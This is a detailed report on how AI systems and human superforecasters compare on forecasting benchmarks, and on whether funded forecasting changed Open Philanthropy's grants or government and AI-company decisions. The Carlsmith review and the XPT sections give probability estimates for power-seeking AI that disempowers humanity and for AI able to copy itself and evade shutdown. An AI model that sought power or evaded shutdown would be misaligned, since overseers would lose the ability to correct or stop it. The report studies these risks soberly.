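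A pseudonymous analyst then did so with FRI's data in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price in their prompt. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

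Copying market prices alone cannot explain Cassi's result. On FRI's newer 100-point scale, where higher is better, a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on market questions, and one who looked up the latest price would score 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Cassi may still start from the price and adjust it, which is sensible when a price exists. FRI's own test models, which have no search tools, scored about 68 with prices and 51.5 without them, barely above the 50 points for answering 50% every time. Accuracy is therefore much less certain on questions with no market, which include many policy questions.

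Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions.

An earlier dispute was about LEAP's fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. FRI's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish group". Good Judgment pointed out that the post left out a passage from the full report in which respondents gave reasons to expect an early win that had little to do with better judgement. They noted that the human score was frozen, many questions were data-heavy, and so many systems were being tested that one might succeed by luck. The post did say that people disagreed about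 the milestone's significance, so FRI had not hidden the point, but "bullish" suggests more confidence in AI forecasters than many of these superforecasters expressed.

FRI does not appear to have replied to Good Judgment directly. It plans a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and some that take a range instead of a yes or no as the answer. It also told Dominus that it intends to retire the leaderboard for models that are not given market prices. That would remove the most direct public evidence of how models perform without them.

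### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cups

Metaculus tests human and AI forecasters at the same time, so its human baseline is not fixed at an earlier date. In February 2026 it relaunched its AI tournaments as FutureEval. The programme ranks standard models given the same prompt, runs contests for developers' bots with $175,000 in yearly prizes, and compares both with human forecasters. At the launch, Metaculus (2026) projected that models would overtake its ordinary users by April 2026 and its Pro forecasters by mid-2027.

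In the spring tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days per question and could read one another's forecasts, while the bots had the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

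| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%. The difference in spring was not statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large lead in earlier seasons as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but most of that lead has since disappeared. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros still outscored every individual bot. The Pros' team was more accurate on 64% of the questions, but its overall lead was small because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

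Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That summer, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the next Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

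A Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck matters a lot. Only two of the ten best humans in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest. Several AI companies also compete, which raises the chance that one of them will win. Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. FutureEval is better evidence, and it suggests that the best AI systems are now close to the best human teams on questions that resolve within a few months.

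### AIRO

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI publishes the median and repeats the exercise weekly.

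The next table compares the first results with the medians for LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

| Event | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | LEAP experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

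Almost all of the difference between the forecasts for 2050 concerns AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5 points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. This calculation is rough, because medians don't subtract exactly, but it suggests that the models' forecasts for other dangers are close to the experts'.

The panel is also small, with only four models, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Their forecasts for AI catastrophe by 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two forecasts must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, at least 3 percentage points above Opus 5's. Replacing one model could noticeably change the median even if nothing in the world had changed.

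Forecasting Research Institute staff cite ForecastBench as a reason to take the forecasts seriously. It is weak evidence for dates such as 2050, because every forecast that has resolved on the benchmark covers about two years at most. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors on small probabilities, so a model could overstate every small risk threefold and still rank near the top. If the true risk were 2% and a model forecast 6%, the expected penalty for the error would be (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016, less than a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

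The XPT found no clear link between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, and there is no evidence yet of a stronger link for AI models. The models are also not an independent check on human opinion, because they can access the XPT, LEAP and company leaders' predictions online and probably learned from similar material in training. AIRO is most useful for tracking how the same models' forecasts change in response to news from week to week, provided FRI separates those changes from the effects of adding or removing models.

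### Conditional and causal questions

AI systems have a weaker record on the conditional questions that matter for policy. About a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed the problem with FRI's researchers, an FRI test found that the systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand what a condition meant. Their poor results on pairs of events in 2024 also suggest this weakness. The researchers expected gradual improvement, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new benchmark.

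AIRO includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than it expects. When the models assumed an outcome at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. FRI has also published preliminary forecasts under different policies. These policy forecasts are closer to what a government would want than the headline numbers, but they depend on a skill that the models recently lacked.

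AI systems might be able to estimate a policy's effect by comparing forecasts with and without the policy for every combination of other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the economy was already weak, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for software. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

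FRI's researchers are using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, to investigate whether AI systems confuse correlation with causation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which lets them observe causal effects that can't be observed in the real world. Results from the game can't show how accurately AI systems would predict the effects of a real law.

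AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. FRI's researchers said that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't correct the problem, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

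### What human panels are still for

Astral Codex Ten used an AI forecaster from FutureSearch to estimate the probability that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. The similar estimates don't prove that the AI forecasts are accurate, but at these prices a funder could buy hundreds of them for the cost of one from a human team.

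That makes it hard to justify paying a human panel just for a forecast on short-run questions with plenty of data. Someone still has to pay people to forecast some of the same questions as the AI systems, or nobody will know how the two compare. ForecastBench went two years without a new human round, which weakens its central claim. FutureEval produced a new comparison with only ten Pros and 99 questions.

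Panels such as LEAP also aim to find out what experts believe and why, which cheap AI forecasts do not reveal. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents experts' probabilities alongside those of the Metaculus community and three companies' AI systems, and includes the AI systems' reasoning. On distant risks, where neither people nor AI systems have a track record, human panels are worth paying for mainly if they produce arguments and evidence that an AI system could not have found in the work of earlier panels.

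## Evidence on the funder's own decisions

Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme aimed mainly to improve high-stakes decisions, and the decisions it could observe most easily were Open Philanthropy's own grants. Tereick confirmed in February 2024 that the earlier forecasting grants had been made partly to inform those decisions. Staff could draw on their own predictions, forecasts the organisation commissioned, and public exercises run by groups it funded, such as the XPT. The most data is available on the staff predictions, but the XPT has the clearest claimed effect on what Open Philanthropy funded.

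### Predictions about grants

Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant write an internal case for it, which can include a table of predictions. One prediction was a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. If the grant goes ahead, the predictions go into a database. The person who made them usually marks each one true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

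Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions up to March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 true or false and set aside 115, for instance because the wording was too vague. The other 487 were overdue.

About half of the scored predictions came true. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Untrained volunteers in the first year of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 and the Metaculus crowd 0.150, but they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts.

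| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto considered staff reasonably well calibrated except when they were more than 90% sure. That exception rests on only eight predictions, three of which failed. Bad luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if each prediction had an independent 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time.

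Staff were probably somewhat overconfident at lower probabilities too. Only 69% of predictions in the 70–80% band came true, though many were presumably at 75% or 80%, because staff favoured round numbers and each band includes its upper limit. After a reader raised the point, Prieto fitted a straight line to the ten bands. A slope of 1 would mean perfect calibration, and a lower slope would mean overconfidence. The 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1.

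Calibration was not the main weakness, however. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Separation measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. The maximum here was 0.25, and staff reached 0.037. Perfect calibration would have improved the overall score only to 0.213. Luke Muehlhauser, who then oversaw the forecasting grants, thought people could become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge but needed to do research to separate successes from failures. Staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes.

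Roughly half of the predictions had a horizon of two years or less, and 13% had a horizon of at least four years. Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, but this probably doesn't mean that the distant future is as easy to predict. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range questions that look hopeless and choose ones about well-defined processes.

He also lists problems that could make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The same person usually chose the event, made the forecast and judged the result, so staff could have picked easy events or settled ambiguous cases in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. The scored predictions were not a random sample, because staff often waited until renewal to score predictions about active grants. If the 487 overdue predictions averaged a Brier score of 0.30, the overall score would be no better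 than answering 50% every time. He also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

At a workshop in June 2022, Prieto (2022) reported in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* that staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a later edition. When Tereick launched the forecasting programme in 2024, he still cited the 2022 study as his example of what the team might publish about its internal work.

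### From a good forecast to a better grant

Good calibration would not show that the predictions improved any grants. Muehlhauser (2016) explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that a grant decision depends on what will happen both with and without the grant. The published examples mostly cover what will happen with it. Someone who gives a grantee an 80% chance of hiring two researchers may be perfectly calibrated, but the grant achieved little if another donor would have paid for the same researchers.

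The database also contains few predictions about projects that Open Philanthropy turned down, because staff log predictions only after a grant is approved. Readers therefore can't use it to judge whether the funder chose better projects than it rejected. In one published example, staff predicted an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Staff could get such predictions right just by knowing their colleagues' preferences.

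Some staff doubted that writing predictions was worthwhile, partly because they saw little connection to decisions. Prieto told the workshop that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. He wondered whether staff should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad questions of strategy. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grants, Prieto said he wasn't sure and would defer to the decision-makers, but he had the impression that they treated predictions as one of several pieces of evidence.

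GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also forecasts the results of its grants. It made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and reviewed the 198 with known results. It called its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do on the exercise.

A forecast is useful for a grant decision only if it could change the decision. Suppose a $1 million grant would produce benefits worth $3 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, while the next-best use of the money would produce benefits worth $1.5 million for certain. The grant is the better choice if its chance of success is above 50%. If staff put the chance at 70%, then without further information they would make the grant and expect $2.1 million in benefits.

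They could first pay for a more careful forecast. The table compares two well-calibrated forecasting teams that might be hired.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible forecasts | 60% or 80%, equally likely | 40% (two times in five) or 90% (three times in five) |
| Decision | Make the grant either way | Make the grant only at 90% |
| Expected Brier score (0.21 without a new forecast) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
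| Expected benefits | $2.1 million | $2.22 million |
| Gain from the forecast | Nothing | $120,000 |

Team A would make the funder's forecast more accurate without changing the funder's decision, while Team B could push the estimate below the threshold and so move the money to the better use. Even Team B is worth hiring only if it costs less than $80,000, because each dollar spent on forecasting could have produced $1.50 in benefits elsewhere. A forecast could also be valuable if it changed the size or design of a grant, but a good Brier score does not show that it did.

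### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to forecast questions that affect its whole AI budget. Joe Carlsmith, one of its research analysts, had written a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The FTX Future Fund started a project in 2022 to have superforecasters review the report, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. According to Open Philanthropy, the $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc. also covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive and of the risk that it would cause extinction or permanently limit humanity's future.

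Carlsmith had broken his argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. The table gives their final medians.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 80% |
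| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

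The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% against 25%). As in the XPT, the main disagreement was over what advanced AI would do.

The product of the superforecasters' six medians is 0.2%, a fifth of their overall answer. On the separate AGI questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those answers imply a risk of at least 2.4%, though over a much longer period. A funder that wanted one number from the review could have picked anything from 0.2% to 6%, depending on the question.

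Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also expected many thoughtful people to put the risk lower than he did. Another reason he gave for not deferring was that he thought the last step was largely a matter of ethics. But he acknowledged that higher estimates would have made him more confident in his view, so to be consistent he had to lower his confidence at least a little.

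His published response covers his beliefs but mentions no grants. Whether a fall from 5% to 1% should change any grants depends on how high the risk must be for AI safety work to be the best use of the money. If the threshold is 0.5%, both estimates lead to the same budget, but if it is 2%, the superforecasters' figure would redirect all of it. Under the terms of the invented example, the contract would have paid for itself if it was relevant to about $2.9 million of grants, a small amount for this funder, but only if it could have changed them.

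Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, commented on the forum copy of Tereick's announcement that he thought the review had not been very useful. He added that a similar exercise with better reviews and forecasts might be.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress over periods from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy could use the forecasts before the questions resolved, but after four years of making AI grants, it was still waiting to check more than a third of the forecasts.

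### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched an essay contest to find new considerations that could influence its views on AI. At the launch, it required entrants to address either how likely AGI was by 1 January 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest was a much smaller successor to the abandoned Future Fund prize, according to Open Philanthropy (2023).

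Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. The six winning essays shared $225,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). The Future Fund had offered its largest prizes for work that moved its probabilities past stated thresholds. Open Philanthropy instead fixed the total in advance, so a prize shows that the judges preferred an essay to other entries, but doesn't show that the essay changed their estimates.

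Only staff judged the essays. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, worried that most entries would come from people who already shared the funder's outlook, and that staff might miss a good point from someone who saw things very differently. Schukraft said they had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to change the staff's own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. Using staff was a sensible way to find persuasive essays, but it gave the contest no independent check on whether the staff should have been persuaded. The Future Fund had planned to use its panel of superforecasters for that kind of check.

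When the results came out in September 2023, some readers inferred from the choice of winners that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. An employee replied that the essays had not collectively changed the judges' views much. The judges had wanted the best challenges to their position, so the winners were more sceptical than the staff. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the judges' estimates before and after reading the entries, or to have linked any grant to an essay.

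*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) also describes a separate $75,000 prize, awarded to FRI for the XPT report, as part of this search for challenges to the funder's worldview. The prize, paid after the report was published, shows that the funder valued the report but not that the report changed any grants.

### The XPT and the call for AI benchmarks

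The best-documented claim of an effect on grants concerns Open Philanthropy's November 2023 request for proposals, which offered funding for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, for example by using a web browser, instead of just answering a question. Open Philanthropy says the call funded $25 million in grants before closing in July 2024.

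FRI's chief executive says the XPT partly inspired this call. He says the tournament's forecasters expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that their forecasts showed progress on those benchmarks would not settle disagreements about AI's impact. He says FRI was told this played a role in the call's conception and launch.

The published request largely supports the point about disagreement. Ajeya Cotra drafted most of it, with two colleagues. They argued that observers with different starting intuitions draw different conclusions from the existing evidence, and that debate seldom brings them together. Their example in Open Philanthropy's request is the XPT:

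| | Most concerned third | Least concerned third |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk of extinction by AI by 2100 | 7.5% | 0.01% |
| Expected top score on MATH by 2030 | About 87% | About 87% |
| Expected top score on MMLU by 2030 | About 89% | About 89% |

The two groups in the XPT gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of 750, but they expected AI to get the same test scores. If AI reached 87% on MATH, neither group would have much reason to change its mind about the risk. These forecasts are a strong argument for building other tests.

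Cotra and her colleagues also cited FRI's later debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030, while the concerned group gave 28.3%. The Open Philanthropy request calls the debate preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic benchmarks can change people's minds. But the debate showed only that sceptics expected to change their minds if evaluators found this ability, and participants sometimes misjudged how they would react.

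The point about benchmarks reaching their limits has less support. The request does not attribute this prediction to the XPT, and its main criticism of existing benchmarks is that almost none measure the difficult, open-ended tasks of most professions. FRI's summary is reasonable, since the XPT's forecasts of 87% and 89% imply that the two benchmarks would be close to their limits by 2030. But by the time of the call, GPT-4 already scored close to 87% on MATH when it could run code, so staff who followed AI closely could see the problem without a tournament.

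Other evidence makes some influence plausible. Ezra Karger of FRI commented on a draft, and Javier Prieto, who later joined the forecasting team, helped develop the idea and investigate grants. The request cites many other influences, including academics' critiques of benchmarks, AI companies' public statements and informal conversations with AI researchers. FRI has an interest in claiming credit, and it received one of the call's smaller grants, for its own forecasting benchmark.

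The XPT probably helped shape the argument for the call, but it is much less clear that Open Philanthropy would have spent the money differently without it. If there was a 5% chance that Open Philanthropy would not have issued the call without the XPT, the tournament redirected an expected $1.25 million. The benefit of redirecting that money depends on how much better the benchmark grants were than whatever it would otherwise have funded.

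Open Philanthropy excluded tournaments and expert surveys from the benchmark call and gave the XPT as an example. According to Coefficient Giving, a companion call for research on the effects of language models closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including one for an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The panel was almost certainly LEAP. Some of the money for studying disagreements about AI therefore went back into forecasting.

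Tereick claimed a broader effect in 2024, writing that the XPT had certainly changed the beliefs of some people in the effective altruism movement and, through them, influenced careers and the allocation of resources. He gave no specific examples. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that superforecasters worry much less about existential risk than most people in the movement, and doubted that their view had changed how the movement spends its money. The forecasts could have had some influence without visibly shifting spending, since a much lower estimate of the risk can still be above the threshold for funding.

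### Records that would show an effect

Open Philanthropy would need a dated record of what staff intended before they saw a forecast, and what they did afterwards, to show that the forecast changed a grant. It would also need an estimate of what the money would have achieved elsewhere and, later, the results, to show that the change was an improvement. Records of rejected applications matter as much as records of grants, because a forecast may be most valuable when it prevents a bad grant.

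Some of this information probably exists, because staff set out their reasons and doubts in the internal case for each grant and the database holds their predictions and later scores. Little of it is public. The grant page for FRI's forecasting benchmark, for instance, gives only the amount, the purpose, the call for proposals that funded it and the focus area. Open Philanthropy did not usually publish pages for contracts, though it made an exception for the Carlsmith review. In 2022 Prieto wrote that most of the information needed to understand a grant was confidential by default.

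FRI's chief executive also says FRI has completed commissioned research to directly inform Coefficient Giving's grants. He does not name the grants or say whether the research changed them. The claim is credible, since Coefficient Giving is FRI's largest known donor and the two organisations work closely together, but outsiders can't check it.

Coefficient Giving could publish useful evidence without exposing its grantees. It could report how many recommendations changed after staff saw a forecast, how often the change was to reject or resize a grant, and how much money was involved. It could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which proposals receive an outside forecast before the decision, then comparing the decisions and results. In 2022, Prieto described a more limited trial in which colleagues suggested predictions for grants they were not handling. He thought it was too early to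 judge the trial, and that it would be hard to expand because staff had little time to explain each grant to an outsider. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the results.

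## Use by governments and AI companies, and the dispute over value for money

FRI, INFER and the Swift Centre all say that governments or AI companies have used their forecasts, but none of them has publicly identified a decision that would have gone differently without one. They offer weaker evidence of use, such as paid commissions, briefings and citations. A client who pays for a forecast presumably expects it to be worth the price, and an official at a briefing has at least heard it, but an author who cites a forecast may have read only the summary.

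| Evidence | What it establishes | Public example outside Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Documented decision | Someone acted differently because of a forecast | None named for AI |
| Commissioned forecast | Someone thought the answer worth paying for | GiveWell's purchase of forecasts of US foreign aid |
| Briefing or workshop | Officials heard the forecast or helped frame it | INFER's workshops on Iran and semiconductors |
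| Citation | An author thought the work worth mentioning | Policy reports that FRI says cite its research |

The clearest record of a commission concerns foreign aid rather than AI. In March 2025 GiveWell paid Good Judgment Inc. $72,000 to forecast how much foreign aid the US government would provide, particularly for global health. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of GiveWell's explanation, GiveWell thought the forecasts could help it adjust its grantmaking strategy and that publishing them could help others. The explanation does not cover how GiveWell later used them. Metaculus's monthly reports for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a similar case in government.

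### What FRI says it has influenced

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of FRI, set out its claims in a reply to Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He said FRI could not share many of the details.

| Claim | Detail given | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| FRI informed AI companies' decisions on capability scaling policies | Work on biological and cyber risks, with no company named | The published biorisk study, but not its effect |
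| FRI advised senior US national security officials | ForecastBench attracted interest from senior decision-makers | Nothing about the advice |
| FRI informed research at US and UK agencies | Contacts with the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's AI testing centre and the UK science ministry | The agencies could confirm the contacts |
| Major policy reports cite FRI | The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and RAND reports | The citations |

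The first claim matters most for AI. A capability scaling policy sets out which safeguards a company will add once its models reach certain abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. To write one, the company has to judge which abilities raise the danger and which safeguards reduce it. FRI's biorisk study asked experts both questions, so companies could plausibly have consulted FRI. Rosenberg mentions "focused partnerships", and another commenter on Abramovitch's post understood that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning. But Rosenberg doesn't name any threshold or safeguard that changed. He describes the EU's code of practice for AI developers as one of several efforts to track these risks, without saying that any clause draws on FRI's forecasts.

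Some readers doubted that such influence would be beneficial. They argued either that the companies' policies are weak or ignored and would have been the same without FRI, or that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have made the policies worse. Rosenberg replied that superforecasters and domain experts have so far mostly agreed about AI's biological and cyber risks, which answers the second objection but not the first.

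He is more cautious about the named agencies. He says that FRI has given them presentations and continues to talk with them, and that the "potential to inform decisions" there is highly important. An agency may hear a presentation on LEAP without changing its plans.

The citations are the easiest claim to check, since the International AI Safety Report (a review of the evidence for policymakers) and Stanford University's AI Index are both public. FRI has set targets for prominent citations. That is reasonable for a research institute whose influence is diffuse, but it gives FRI an incentive to produce figures that are easy to quote, such as LEAP's misreported 23% chance of rapid progress.

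The Swift Centre makes similar claims about its own advice. A staff member commented on Abramovitch's post that the centre had worked with leading AI companies to inform their decisions and was advising a UK minister's team on a central part of the minister's policy. The staff member was also about to start a secondment advising an influential decision-making committee. The comment names neither the minister nor the committee. However, the Swift Centre says that most of its income comes from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. If so, this is evidence of usefulness that a citation can't provide, because clients who got nothing useful would eventually stop paying.

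### INFER's government partners

*A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022) lists partners in the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, who helped INFER choose its subjects. INFER and these officials broke down strategic questions about events ten or more years away into short-run questions that would give early signs of the answer. According to INFER, the factors in US AI competitiveness included academic research, human capital and technological innovation.

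The officials received quarterly reports with probabilities, trends and forecasters' reasons. INFER also sent alerts when a forecast moved sharply, including one in November 2022 about an expected fall in China's chip production. INFER found that officials valued the reasons at least as much as the probabilities.

INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops that the programme held in 2023 with experts from inside and outside the US defence and intelligence agencies, on Iran's nuclear capabilities and its influence on armed groups. It also describes similar work on semiconductor supply chains. That year INFER put the same questions about AI and misinformation to its own forecasters and to people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar for senior officials and policy experts that the Defense Department funds. The two groups gave strikingly different forecasts of AI's immediate risks.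 The difference prompted further discussion at the seminar, which is modest evidence that the forecasts had some influence.

INFER names no policy that changed, and adoption seems to have been slower than it had hoped. At the end of 2022 it expected to open an internal site for the whole US government in 2023, but its review of that year did not mention one. When the programme moved to RAND in 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) said the founders had planned to expand to classified government sites in the future. Officials cannot put secret information on a public site, so without an internal one they may have had to leave out the details that mattered most to them.

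### Whether officials act on forecasts

Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, published by fp21, a group that studies how the US makes foreign policy. He found strong evidence that some methods make forecasts more accurate, but warned that accurate forecasts may not improve policy because policymakers often ignore them. In one experiment, forecasters with national security experience were more likely than those without it to ignore high-quality advice from an algorithm, and they ended up less accurate.

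The fp21 review is harsher about foresight exercises, in which groups work through possible futures without trying to predict which will happen. The people who run them tend to measure success by participants' satisfaction, endorsements from decision-makers and references in policy documents. A year after a workshop on the future of farming in Mali, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy. Participants in a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health system recalled twenty years later that people had quickly forgotten the scenarios. FRI produces forecasts that can be scored, which these exercises do not, but its public evidence of influence is similar, consisting largely of citations and its own account of officials' interest.

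US intelligence agencies have had more time than most institutions to adopt crowd forecasting, since IARPA funded the tournament that identified the superforecasters. Yet outside experts keep recommending the first steps:

- Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed current and former national security officials. It recommended a forecasting platform in a central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence, and the use of probabilities in guidelines for analysts.
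- MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023) argued that a platform would also help separate groups share information and would record how accurate past forecasts had been.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes adding forecasts to regular intelligence briefings, letting policymakers request them, and reviewing how they influenced decisions.

In May 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) was still arguing for fitting forecasting methods to the structured techniques that analysts already use. The agencies' need for so much of this advice suggests that crowd forecasting is not routine there, although they may use it more in classified work than public documents show.

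Tetlock thinks status is part of the problem. An expert who calls something "a distinct possibility" may mean anything from 20% to 80%, and so can't be clearly wrong. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said that high-status experts who give numbers can at best keep their standing, and more often risk losing it. Karger told the same panel that researchers often start from the academic literature but should start from questions that policymakers care about. Another speaker, the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem, judges disaster policy by the harm it avoids, such as a death toll of 4,000 instead of 100,000, and by that standard an accurate forecast has no value if nobody uses it to prepare.

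The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect real decisions. She mentioned the trial in the discussion of Abramovitch's post, and no results appear to be available yet. Vivalt expects most organisations interested in forecasts to do nothing substantive with them.

Vivalt has found forecasts useful in her own work for deciding how many participants an experiment needs. Researchers estimate the size of an effect before running an experiment, because the number of participants required is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. If forecasters expect an effect half as large as the researchers do, detecting it takes four times as many participants. These forecasts are also easy to improve. In Vivalt's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further small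 adjustments cut the remainder by another 60%, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. Five forecasts were enough to get much of the benefit of averaging.

### The 2024 debate

When Open Philanthropy made forecasting a focus area in February 2024, several forum users asked why companies weren't paying for forecasts if they were so useful. One suggested that although a company gains from good predictions, its executives mostly risk being exposed for bad ones. Another replied that this did not explain why companies' owners weren't buying forecasts.

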